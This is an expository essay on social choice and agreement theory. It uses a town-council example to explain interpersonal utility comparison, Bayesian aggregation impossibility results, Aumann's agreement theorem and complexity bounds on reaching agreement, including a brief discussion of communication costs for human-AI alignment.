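The economist Ken Binmore thinks a society already has a standard for comparing people's values. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, he argues that social evolution shapes people's extended preferences, which he calls empathetic preferences, and tends to make them alike. These shared preferences then fix the exchange rate between one person's values and another's. Harsanyi tried to derive this uniformity from the laws of psychology, whereas Binmore attributes it to people living together.

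His explanation comes from game theory. Two hunters who meet every day could share their meat equally or split it 70–30. If both expected it, either split could last as an equilibrium, meaning that neither hunter would gain by abandoning it alone. Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved because groups needed a way to settle on one of many efficient equilibria. On his account, imagining that you might turn out to be anyone is a stylised version of such a norm.

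In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Paul Seabright (2006) doubts this history. He points out that Binmore assumes people care only about themselves, so Binmore has to claim that hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation. But in a group like that, a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage, which makes it hard to explain why one evolved.

A simpler evolutionary argument is that humans belong to one species, so their utility functions should be similar enough to compare. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds this unconvincing as it stands, because cultural learning was crucial to the evolution of human thought and can make people psychologically different. Schulz still thinks a fuller account of how genes, culture and technology evolved together supports some comparisons. Ana and Ben grew up in the same town and might well agree about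 whose headache is worse. They are less likely to share a standard for comparing treatment with respect for graves, since they may have experienced both very differently.

Even a standard that everyone shares may be unjust. If custom has long counted a servant's hunger as half as important as a master's, the servants may have come to accept that rate. Binmore can explain why such a rate lasts, but his explanation gives the servants no reason to think it is right. Mori's geometric-mean weights face the same objection, because they also start from the comparisons people already make.

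### Is any method neutral?

Relative utilitarianism and the variance rule are neutral in three respects. Their results stay the same if Ana and Ben swap preferences or if the options are relabelled, and do not depend on whether a preference concerns health or graves.

The two normalization rules are not neutral about how much each person has at stake. Suppose Ana thinks the clinic is a matter of life and death, while Ben has only a mild preference for keeping the promise. If the scale covers only the available options, both rules can give Ana and Ben equal influence. Using a wider range of options lets Ana's view count for more, but the choice of range is open to dispute. *Statistical normalization methods* leaves open whether its rules measure how strong people's preferences are, correct for unfair differences in strength, or provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. Someone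 who thinks Ana has more at stake could accept the second or third purpose and still think the result is morally wrong.

Refusing to compare people's utilities isn't neutral either. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if such comparisons were impossible. The Pareto principle alone can't rank the full clinic against the untouched land, because Ana and Ben disagree. If the council does nothing until it has a ranking, the land stays untouched, as Ben wanted.

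Ana and Ben could still agree to equal ranges or equal variances as a fair way to share power, much as they might agree to one vote each. But both would have to believe that citizens' moral views deserve an equal say, however wrong some of those views are. So someone who thinks the town should defer to its priests or doctors would reject the method.

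## What happens when people disagree about facts as well?

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so scaling Ana's and Ben's utilities is not enough to apply his theorem. When Ana and Ben considered going to court, both accepted that the request had a 0.6 chance of success. Opponents in real disputes often disagree about what will happen as well as about what matters.

Suppose the council could hold a binding referendum. The town builds the full clinic if most people vote for it, and otherwise leaves the land untouched. Ana is 90% sure the clinic would win and Ben is 90% sure it would lose, so the referendum has an expected utility of 0.9 for each of them.

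Harsanyi treated an option as a list of outcomes with fixed probabilities. Ana and Ben aren't judging the same option by that standard, because she sees a 90% chance of the clinic and he sees 10%. Harsanyi's proof relies on the council using the same probabilities as the citizens, which the council can't do when Ana and Ben disagree.

Savage's version of expected-utility theory can describe the referendum. A prospect assigns an outcome to each *state*, or way the uncertain facts might turn out, without specifying how likely the states are. Savage proved that a person whose ranking of prospects satisfies his axioms ranks them by expected utility, using exactly one set of probabilities, which we can treat as the person's beliefs. Ana and Ben can therefore both be rational while holding different beliefs. The council runs into difficulty when it tries to be rational in the same way while respecting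 them both.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered a group that forms its own probabilities and utilities and then maximises expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
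- If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs meets all four conditions, meaning that the group always takes its probabilities from one particular member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. For two people, as Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain, the theorem has these premises:

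- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies Savage's axioms.
- The joint ranking satisfies them too.
- The joint ranking obeys the strong Pareto principle. It is indifferent when both people are, and it favours an option that one person prefers and the other doesn't mind.
- The two people agree on the order of at least one pair of outcomes, as Ana and Ben do in ranking the mobile clinic above the car park.

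No joint ranking meets the conditions when the two people differ in both their beliefs and their values, meaning that they assign different probabilities and their utility functions differ by more than the choice of zero and unit.

The referendum shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes the council's value for a prospect a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Take a prospect that produces outcome x if most people favour the clinic and outcome y if they don't. With equal weights, the council's value for it is

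0.9u_Ana(x) + 0.1u_Ben(x) + 0.1u_Ana(y) + 0.9u_Ben(y).

Ana's utility counts nine times as much as Ben's if the clinic has a majority, and a ninth as much if it doesn't. The council would therefore rank the full clinic above the untouched land in one state and below it in the other, although neither Ana nor Ben thinks that majority opinion affects which is better. Savage's axioms rule this out because they require the same utility function in every state. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because Ana's influence relative to Ben's would still be 81 times as great with a majority for the clinic as without one.

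The council could escape by giving one of them no weight, but the strong Pareto principle forbids that. A weaker version requires the council to follow only those preferences that everyone holds strictly. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, sets out what this version permits, using a closely related framework:

- If nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, the council must adopt one person's probabilities.
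- If nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', it must adopt one person's utilities.
- If both conditions hold, it must copy one person's whole ranking.

In groups of three or more, people's values or beliefs can overlap enough to break these conditions, and a non-dictatorial rule may then exist.

### Spurious unanimity

A council that rejects these theorems' conclusion has to reject a premise, and most of the literature has attacked the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) does so with the example of a duel, which I give here with slightly different numbers. Eli and Finn have agreed to fight, but either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, losing at −4, and calling off the duel at 0. Each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5 from fighting and prefers to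 fight.

Yet one of them will win and the other will die, so the total is 1 − 4 = −3 whoever wins. A council that gives them equal weight would value the duel at −3 whatever it believed about their marksmanship. But the Pareto principle requires it to rank the duel above no duel. The two men agree only because their opposite values and opposite beliefs happen to cancel out.

Mongin (2015) named this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. It occurs when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. His own example is closer to a moral dispute. The people of a poor, traditional country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some think their way of life is backward, hope that foreign goods and techniques will sweep it away, and expect the bridge to bring those in. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little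 convenience without disturbing it. Mongin thinks that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build.

He argues that a preference alone doesn't give the council a reason to rank one option above another. The council has to look at people's reasons, and in these cases the reasons conflict. Unanimity therefore doesn't settle the question, though the bridge may still be a good idea and the council may still be right to allow the duel.

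Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, on which a decision is legitimate because the citizens made it. This partly answers the objection that the council should not overrule people who all want the same thing. Suppose an improved mobile clinic is worth 0.8 to both Ana and Ben. Both still prefer the referendum, which each values at 0.9, although its total will be 1 whichever side wins and the mobile clinic's is 1.6. If they insist on a referendum, the council may owe them one out of respect for their right to decide, but it could still think that the mobile clinic was better.

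### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for options where everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome, which includes a coin toss but not the duel or the referendum. If everyone is indifferent between two options of this kind, the council must be too. A council that maximises expected utility meets this condition if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

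The result about probabilities is surprising, because the condition applies only where people already agree. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The council must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 50%. Extending this argument shows that the council's probability for any event must be a weighted sum of people's probabilities for that event, with weights adding up to 1.

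The weights for beliefs needn't match the weights for values, so the council could trust Ana more about elections while giving Ben's values equal weight. If it weights Ana and Ben equally on both beliefs and values, it gives the clinic a 50% chance of winning the referendum and chooses the improved mobile clinic. The drawback is that this choice overrules a preference both citizens share.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. A unanimous preference counts if a single set of probabilities would justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds those probabilities. Suppose Ana puts the risk of a flood at 30% and Ben at 10%, and both think a drain is worth building if the risk is above 5%. Their agreement passes, because a belief of 20% would justify it for both. The duel fails because Eli should fight only if his chance of winning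 is above 80%, and Finn only if Eli's chance is below 20%, so no single probability would justify fighting for both.

They defend treating beliefs and tastes differently by arguing that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs show that someone may be mistaken. This argument is convincing when two people trade apples for oranges, but much less convincing for moral views, since Ana thinks Ben is mistaken about how much the promise matters. If the risk of error discredits agreement based on conflicting beliefs, agreement based on conflicting moral views may be suspect for the same reason.

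### The trouble with averaging beliefs

An average of beliefs can depend on whether the council takes it before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose the council averages Ana's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1 to get 0.5, then sees a poll result that is nine times as likely if the clinic has a majority as if it doesn't. The council's probability rises to 0.9. If Ana and Ben see the poll first, hers rises to about 0.99 and his to 0.5, so the average is only about 0.74. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that Dietrich avoids this problem by using a weighted geometric average. In this example, the geometric average gives 0.9 in either order.

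Any kind of average can miss what people's probabilities reveal when taken together, as Mongin illustrates with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both balls are white. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other drew white too, so each gives a 10% probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Any average of their answers is also 10%. But a council that knows the set-up and hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

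Suppose one option produces the mobile clinic if the number is odd and the car park if it is even, and a second option does the reverse. Ana and Ben have the same beliefs about the number and both prefer the mobile clinic, so both choose the first option, and a council that averages their beliefs will choose it too. But the number is even, so the town gets the car park. Pivato and Tchouante give a similar example against restricted Pareto principles, and credit the name "complementary ignorance" to Mongin and Pivato.

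The urn problem disappears if Ana and Ben hear each other's answers, because each can then infer what the other saw. People with limited powers of reasoning might not make that inference.

Brandl combines relative utilitarianism with an equally weighted average of people's probabilities. This is the only rule that satisfies six axioms, one of which, anonymity, requires the council to treat everyone alike. Equal treatment is appealing for values but much less so for facts, because an experienced pollster's forecast counts no more than anyone else's. The rule also leaves out the beliefs of people who are indifferent between all options, so a pollster who doesn't care about the land or any other outcome has no influence. And it can overrule everyone, as the restricted Pareto principle allows.

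### Separating the facts from the values

Pivato and Tchouante think that no single theorem should determine both the council's beliefs and its values, because beliefs should be based on evidence and the right way to combine them depends on the situation. They therefore look for a version of the Pareto principle that restricts only the council's utilities.

Their solution uses events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, however much their other beliefs differ. Ana may expect a hot day tomorrow and Ben a cold one, but both will think there is about a 10% chance that the ninth decimal place of the midday temperature is zero. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people with different beliefs about how a roulette wheel was spun can agree on the odds. People's probabilities get closer together at later decimal places, provided their beliefs about the temperature are spread smoothly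 enough.

Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences that persist as the options depend on ever finer details of this kind. Under some technical conditions, a council satisfies this principle if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities with no negative weights. The council can hold any beliefs about the referendum. Private information causes much less trouble than in the urn example, because a weather forecast that changes Ana's mind about the heat gives her almost no information about the ninth decimal place.

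This is the most convincing repair for anyone who wants to keep Harsanyi's sum, but it leaves the council without a forecast. Pivato and Tchouante offer a second principle for beliefs, which covers choices between options with the same two possible outcomes when everyone agrees which outcome is better. If everyone maximises expected utility, this makes the council's probabilities an average of people's probabilities. The urn problem then returns, because everyone in that example preferred the mobile clinic to the car park. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a related principle from Danan and colleagues, under which the council follows unanimous preferences when people share tastes over the relevant outcomes. The council can then hold a set of probabilities, each an average of ones that individuals consider possible.

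### Leaving some options unranked

A council could instead keep the full Pareto principle and give up completeness. Suppose each person, like the council, has a range of probabilities and ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability in that range. Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that the council's range must lie within the range of each person to whom it gives positive weight. If Ana puts the clinic's chance of winning between 40% and 90% and Ben puts it between 10% and 60%, the council can use 40% to 60% and give weight to both. If Ana's range starts at 70% instead, the ranges don't overlap and the council must give Ana or Ben no weight.

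Nakamura (2026) shows in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that overlapping ranges are not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. The council can give everyone positive weight only if at least one set of probabilities is among the most plausible for every person. If Ana finds 55% most plausible and Ben finds 50% most plausible, the council must ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's figure nearly as plausible. The theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. The rankings Nakamura considers can also violate transitivity and independence, so even a council that gives up three of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may be unable to respect everyone.

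### Is it a clash of values or of forecasts?

These results matter for moral disputes because people who seem to have different values may simply expect different outcomes. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

Suppose Cleo and Dev both oppose the clinic because breaking the promise might destroy people's trust in the council. Cleo thinks this has a 50% chance of happening and would be as bad as losing 20 units. Dev thinks it has only a 10% chance but would be as bad as losing 100. Each expects a loss of 10 units, so they vote the same way on any clinic that both value equally. But if studies of other towns convinced them both that the risk was 10%, Cleo's expected loss would fall to 2 and she would support a clinic worth 5, while Dev would still oppose it.

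Savage's method for telling them apart is to offer bets. Suppose Cleo and Dev are asked whether they would rather win $10 if trust collapses or if it survives. Cleo is indifferent, and Dev chooses survival. This method works only if $10 is worth the same to each of them whether or not trust collapses. Suppose instead that money is worth twice as much to someone once trust has collapsed, because neighbours no longer lend to each other. That person will be indifferent between the bets if they think the probability of collapse is one in three, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to them in both cases would wrongly infer a probability of one half.

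In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin points out that if utilities can vary with the state in this way, infinitely many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same choices. Letting utilities vary would also remove the impossibility, because the council could add up Ana's and Ben's expected utilities and give Ana's more weight if the clinic turned out to have a majority. But nobody could then identify what the council believed, and Mongin thinks this gives up too much of the theory to count as a solution.

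Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind propose asking people what they would prefer if they held a stated set of probabilities. The answers reveal people's values, and comparing the answers with their actual choices reveals their beliefs. Mongin notes that people may be unable to make sense of preferences based on probabilities they don't hold, and that the economist Jacques Drèze distrusts the method because it relies on what people say instead of what they do. A rough version of the question is still useful in the clinic dispute. If Cleo were certain that trust would survive, she would drop her objection to the clinic. Ben would still object, because he thinks the town must keep its promise whether or not breaking it would reduce trust.

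## Does limited computation stop honest people from agreeing?

If Ana and Ben talked until their forecasts of the referendum matched, the council would not have to combine them. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates must agree. Real people argue for years without agreeing, and one obvious explanation is that they lack the time and brainpower. Computer scientists have since worked out how much of each they would need.

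### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with a common prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before receiving any private information. Each then learns something different and revises their probabilities. Aumann proved that if their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

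An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how a conversation can get people there. Suppose a water pipe is leaking under one of four houses in a row, and Ana and Ben start out thinking each house equally likely. They want to know whether the leak is under an end house, number 1 or number 4. Ana has tested a valve that shows which half of the row has the leak. Ben has inspected house 4. Each knows which check the other made, but not the result. The leak is actually under house 1, so Ana knows it is under 1 or 2, and Ben knows it isn't under 4. They take turns to announce the probability of an end house:

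1. Ana says 1/2. This tells Ben nothing, because she would have said 1/2 whichever half the valve showed.
2. Ben says 1/3, since only one of his three remaining houses is at the end.
3. Ana says 1/2 again. If the valve had shown houses 3 and 4, Ben's answer would have ruled out 4 for her, and she would now have said 0. Ben can therefore rule out house 3.
4. Ben has only houses 1 and 2 left, so he says 1/2.

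Ana changed Ben's mind by repeating herself. Each could have worked out the other's estimate before either spoke, but they still disagreed because Ben didn't know whether Ana knew his estimate. This is why the theorem requires the estimates to be common knowledge, not just known to both people.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Ana and Ben commonly know to contain the truth. Ana's information divides this set into pieces. Because her estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number in every piece, so the probability of the event within the whole set is also that number. The same reasoning applies to Ben's estimate. The two estimates are equal because both are the probability of the same event within the same set.

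Ana and Ben treat each other's estimates as evidence, so the figure they agree on need not lie between their starting estimates. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone tosses it twice. Ana and Ben each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads, and both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Ana announces this, Ben infers that she saw heads too, possibly on the other toss, and his estimate rises to about 94%. Ana can then adopt the same figure, whereas splitting the difference would have left them both at 90%.

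*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), the paper under review there, proves that taking turns like this always ends in agreement after finitely many steps, although two people may repeat the same conflicting estimates many times before they agree. The estimate they agree on can also be less informed than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. In the review's example, two people each roll a die in secret and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once, even if both rolled a six and a match is certain.

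Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and a five 16.8%, someone who says 17.0% has revealed a six. But people would have to state and interpret their estimates that precisely. If they round to the nearest 5%, both estimates become 15%, which no more distinguishes a six from a five than an estimate for the fair dice does.

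### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a common prior and common knowledge of the estimates. If people gain that common knowledge through conversation, they must also be honest and trust each other. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the proof also makes less obvious assumptions. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates on it in the standard way. In the leak example, Ben could learn from Ana's second "1/2" only because he knew exactly how she would have reasoned in each case.

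Most of these conditions can be relaxed without losing the result, and *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews several ways to do so. Suppose John and Mary are each estimating the age of a car. They needn't know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge only that John's is at least as high as Mary's, the two must be equal. They also needn't be certain that both are honest and heard each other correctly. If each sees only a small chance of dishonesty or mishearing, their estimates can differ only slightly. They can even have many irrational habits, provided each has a clear-headed part of the mind that treats those habits as possible sources of error, as a careful chief executive would treat reports from unreliable staff.

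The common prior is different, because the theorem fails without it. Harsanyi defended the assumption in the 1960s, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against the assumption, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. But he thought this evidence was inconclusive, because people can respect someone's intelligence and still suspect them of systematic bias.

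Real arguments don't look like the ones in Aumann's theorem. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If both meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be higher or lower than hers, but she shouldn't be able to predict which. In practice, she can safely predict that it will be lower. Cowen and Hanson report that people in laboratory experiments can also predict the direction of each other's disagreement.

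### How long would the conversation last?

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that honest people can reach agreement in a fairly short conversation. He had suspected that they fail to agree in practice because the conversation would have to be absurdly long.

Aaronson considered two people estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and they want these to end up within ε of each other, except with probability δ. He proved that this takes at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, however many relevant facts each person knows.

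The reason is that information raises the average of the squared estimate, taken over all the situations that the common prior allows. Someone who knows nothing about the toss of a fair coin always says 0.5, which gives an average square of 0.25. Someone who has seen the coin land says 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which gives 0.5. When Ben revises his estimate after hearing Ana's, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. If they still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, that gap is more than δε². Every message sent before they agree therefore raises the average square by more than δε², and the average can't exceed 1.

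The messages can also be short. Each person need only say whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation so far. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the bound in the proof includes a constant factor of up to 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For larger groups, the number also grows with the number of people and with how many links separate them in the network through which they talk.

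δ is a probability under the common prior, so the guarantee may not help Ana and Ben if that prior fits the real world badly. Aaronson proved that they would both expect to agree when they start talking, unlike most people entering an argument.

### Reasoners with limited computing power

Even if two people needed to exchange only a thousand messages to agree, they couldn't do it in practice if each message took a billion years to work out. Someone considering 10,000 yes-or-no facts faces 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of the world, which is too many for anyone to calculate probabilities by going through them one at a time.

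Aaronson therefore gave his limited reasoners only two abilities. They can calculate the quantity in question from a full description of the world, and they can imagine random states of the world that fit what either person knows. Before the conversation, Ana imagines many states the world might be in. For each, she imagines many states that Ben would then consider possible, then for each of those, many that she would consider possible, and so on, with one layer for every message. She uses these examples to interpret what Ben says and to estimate what a perfect reasoner would say back.

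Both also add a little random noise to their messages. Otherwise, a perfect reasoner's message could depend on which side of a cut-off an estimate fell, and no reasonable number of examples would settle a close case. With the noise, their conversation is so similar to one between perfect reasoners that a judge with unlimited computing power could barely tell the difference.

Aaronson's method requires an enormous amount of computation. Its computing time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals 10⁹ when ε and δ are both 0.1. Even when both are 1/2, so that people count as agreeing if they are usually no more than half the scale apart, the method uses more than 2³⁶'⁸⁶⁴ calls to the two basic abilities.

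Aaronson nevertheless concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. The computing time doesn't grow exponentially with how much the two people know, so knowing a lot doesn't by itself prevent them from agreeing. This time is also an upper limit for one method, and computer scientists often improve on a first workable algorithm that is far too slow. Aaronson's reasoners are also unrealistically limited, because after each message they can't imagine new states that fit the conversation so far and have to keep searching the original ones.

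This shows that agreement needn't become harder as people learn more, but not that any person could carry out the method. The result about messages supports Aaronson's conclusion better, and so does the way people actually disagree. If people disagreed only because they ran out of time, their estimates should change unpredictably while they talked, as the theorem requires. Instead, most people's estimates stay close to where they started.

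### Errors and origins

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Bayesian wannabes" for people who want to reason perfectly with probability, starting from a common prior, but can't do all the calculations. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) proved that if two such people accept that their estimates pass some easily computed consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

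Suppose Ana gives the clinic a 70% chance of reducing deaths and Ben gives it 50%, and neither changes their estimate after hearing the other's. By Hanson's result, they must also disagree about the average error in someone's estimates across all possible states of the world. Perhaps Ben thinks Ana is generally too optimistic, and she thinks he is generally too pessimistic. This average doesn't depend on which state is actual, so nothing Ana has seen at the hospital can explain that disagreement. Their dispute therefore isn't fundamentally about information, even if it began when they learned different things.

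Cowen and Hanson tentatively call most disagreements dishonest because, they argue, people start with a prior on which they reason better than others, while disapproving of anyone else who does the same. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They think self-deception usually hides the dishonesty.

Aaronson has a kinder explanation for disagreement. Before his research, he would have blamed it on either computational limits or someone's dishonesty, irrationality or indifference to truth. Afterwards he blamed the assumption of a common prior. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly give five-year-olds their prior, rather than leading them to update a shared prior over all possible religions. He also doubts that anything could determine a single correct prior. Human genes can't, because a prior that covers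 everything must assign some probability to having the experiences of an alien, and it isn't clear why the alien should start from a different prior. A rule that favours simple hypotheses can't either, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them.

The usual reply is to ask what made two people's priors differ. If it was their teachers, we can go back to before they met those teachers and treat the teaching as information. If it was their genes, they should question their confidence in an opinion that depends on an accident of birth. Aaronson accepts that some priors are more rational than others, but denies that exactly one is rational. Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt that prior.

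### Starting from different priors

Enough shared evidence will bring people with different priors to agree if they know how the evidence is related to the truth. But the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that even a tiny doubt about how to read the evidence can leave a large, permanent disagreement.

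Suppose Ana and Ben read reports on whether breaking promises has damaged trust in other towns, and both start out thinking damage is as likely as not. Ana is 98% sure that such reports are right 60% of the time, while Ben is 98% sure that they are right 80% of the time. Each also gives a 1% chance that the reports are right only 40% of the time, and Ben gives his remaining 1% to Ana's figure of 60%. They read thousands of reports, and 60% of them say that trust was damaged.

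Two explanations fit: either there was damage and the reports are right 60% of the time, or there was none and they are right 40% of the time. Ana finds the first 98 times as likely as the second, so she is about 99% sure of the damage. Ben had dismissed both as equally improbable, so he stays at 50%. More reports won't help, because both explanations predict the same share of reports claiming damage. It also wouldn't help if Ben had been 99.998% sure of his original figure, because the result depends on how he divides his remaining doubt.

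Ana and Ben could try to agree on a common prior through conversation. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates what that would cost. The paper is about getting people and AI systems to agree on what the systems should aim for, but its theorems cover any group of N agents who have to agree on M objectives, each of which assigns a number to every possible state. The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, and then continue roughly as in Aaronson's method. If there are D possible states, the number of messages is at most of order

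MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term arises because people start from different priors. Unlike Aaronson's limit, it depends on how much they know. Thirty yes-or-no facts make D about a billion, so two people discussing one objective could need billions of messages. Nayebi also proves that in some cases agents must exchange at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method they use and however clever they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For a broad class of methods, in which no single bit can change anyone's mind too sharply, the minimum also grows in proportion to D.

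For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper limit on the time is exponential in D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective, and ε and δ of 1/2, the limit is around 10 to the power of 10¹³ calls to their basic abilities. This figure is too high, because Aaronson's formula for two people gives a vastly smaller number for the same ε and δ. But some of the slowdown is unavoidable for methods that rely on imagining random examples. If Ana's and Ben's priors differ only over one extremely rare possibility, they may have to imagine an exponential number of states before they find it.

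Nayebi concludes that nobody can align an AI system with all human values at once, and that developers should choose a small set that people can agree on. Aaronson's optimism about complexity therefore depends heavily on the assumption he rejects, that people share a common prior. If they do, they need few messages to agree however much they know, but otherwise the number of messages may grow with everything they might need to consider.

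### Agreement without priors

Another possibility is to drop priors and rely on experience. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor and a computer model who take turns predicting a new patient's outcome each day until they agree. Both later see what happened.

The doctor and the model can agree without being perfect reasoners, as long as each one's predictions are *calibrated* given what the other has just said. For example, on the days when the doctor has just said 30% and the model replies 40%, the outcome must occur 40% of the time. The doctor's predictions must meet the same condition. If both do, and there are enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require the common prior or the impossible calculations.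 On the days when they come this close, their final prediction is also more accurate than either's first one.

Limited computation isn't an obstacle here, because a simple algorithm can keep the model calibrated, but the method requires observing the outcomes. A doctor whose 40% forecasts are miscalibrated can learn this from what happens to the patients, whereas if Ben says there is a 40% chance that breaking a promise to the dead is wrong, he has no outcome to check his estimate against.

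In another version of the method, the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of predictions. They need only about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when both numbers are 0.1. However, the model has no values of its own, and both judge the treatments by the doctor's utility function. They therefore agree on which treatment best serves the doctor's values.

People can agree quickly and still choose a poor action. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study people who want the same result but have different information. They construct cases in which everyone immediately agrees on the best action, but it achieves very little because nobody has shared the information that would have pointed to a better one. The two people with dice would have the same problem if they had to bet on whether their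 rolls matched. Both would bet against a match, even when both had rolled a six.

Agreement may also be temporary, because the next message can end it. Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement *lasting* once the agreed action never changes again. Lasting agreement guarantees a minimum level of success, but reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of different things each person might have seen. If each might have seen a million different things, the two may need around a million rounds of announcing their favourite action, although either could have described exactly what they saw in 20 bits. People who want to make good decisions together should probably spend less time comparing conclusions and more time sharing what led to them.

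### Agreement about what?

In all these results, everyone is estimating the same thing. Aumann's two people estimate the probability of one event. Aaronson's and Nayebi's agents may be unsure which state the world is in, but they all use the same rule to assign a number to each state.

Ana and Ben could use such a conversation to settle how many people come to harm on the long drive to hospital, or how a court is likely to rule. But the theorems apply separately to Ana's moral standard and to Ben's. They would agree that the full clinic scores 1 by her standard and 0 by his, and still disagree about whether to build it.

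Cowen and Hanson think Aumann's argument can extend to morality if people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Ana and Ben would then both be estimating whether the one correct moral standard allows the town to break its promise, so each should treat the other's conviction as evidence.

Even so, the comparison with ordinary facts is imperfect. Many philosophers hold that basic moral principles, if true, are true in every possible world. If so, a dispute about them is more like a dispute about a long multiplication than one about the weather, because neither side has evidence the other lacks. Hanson's result suggests that such a dispute is really about who is more likely to be mistaken. A calculator can settle that in arithmetic, but Ben could judge how reliable Ana is about morality only by checking her past moral judgements against his own, and she would reject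 that test.

They would also need a common prior over moral standards. Ben's prior presumably makes it very likely that promises to the dead are binding, and Ana's doesn't. Someone who is confident of this before hearing any evidence already holds most of Ben's moral view, so requiring Ana and Ben to share a prior assumes away much of the disagreement that their conversation was supposed to resolve.

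If Ben doesn't think he is estimating anything, the theorems are even less useful. He may regard keeping the promise as a commitment, and Ana's disagreement might make him reconsider without being evidence about a quantity they are both trying to estimate. The theorems would be more useful if his principle and Ana's were both rough guides to some further standard that the two of them share.

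## Are different moral codes shortcuts to one standard?

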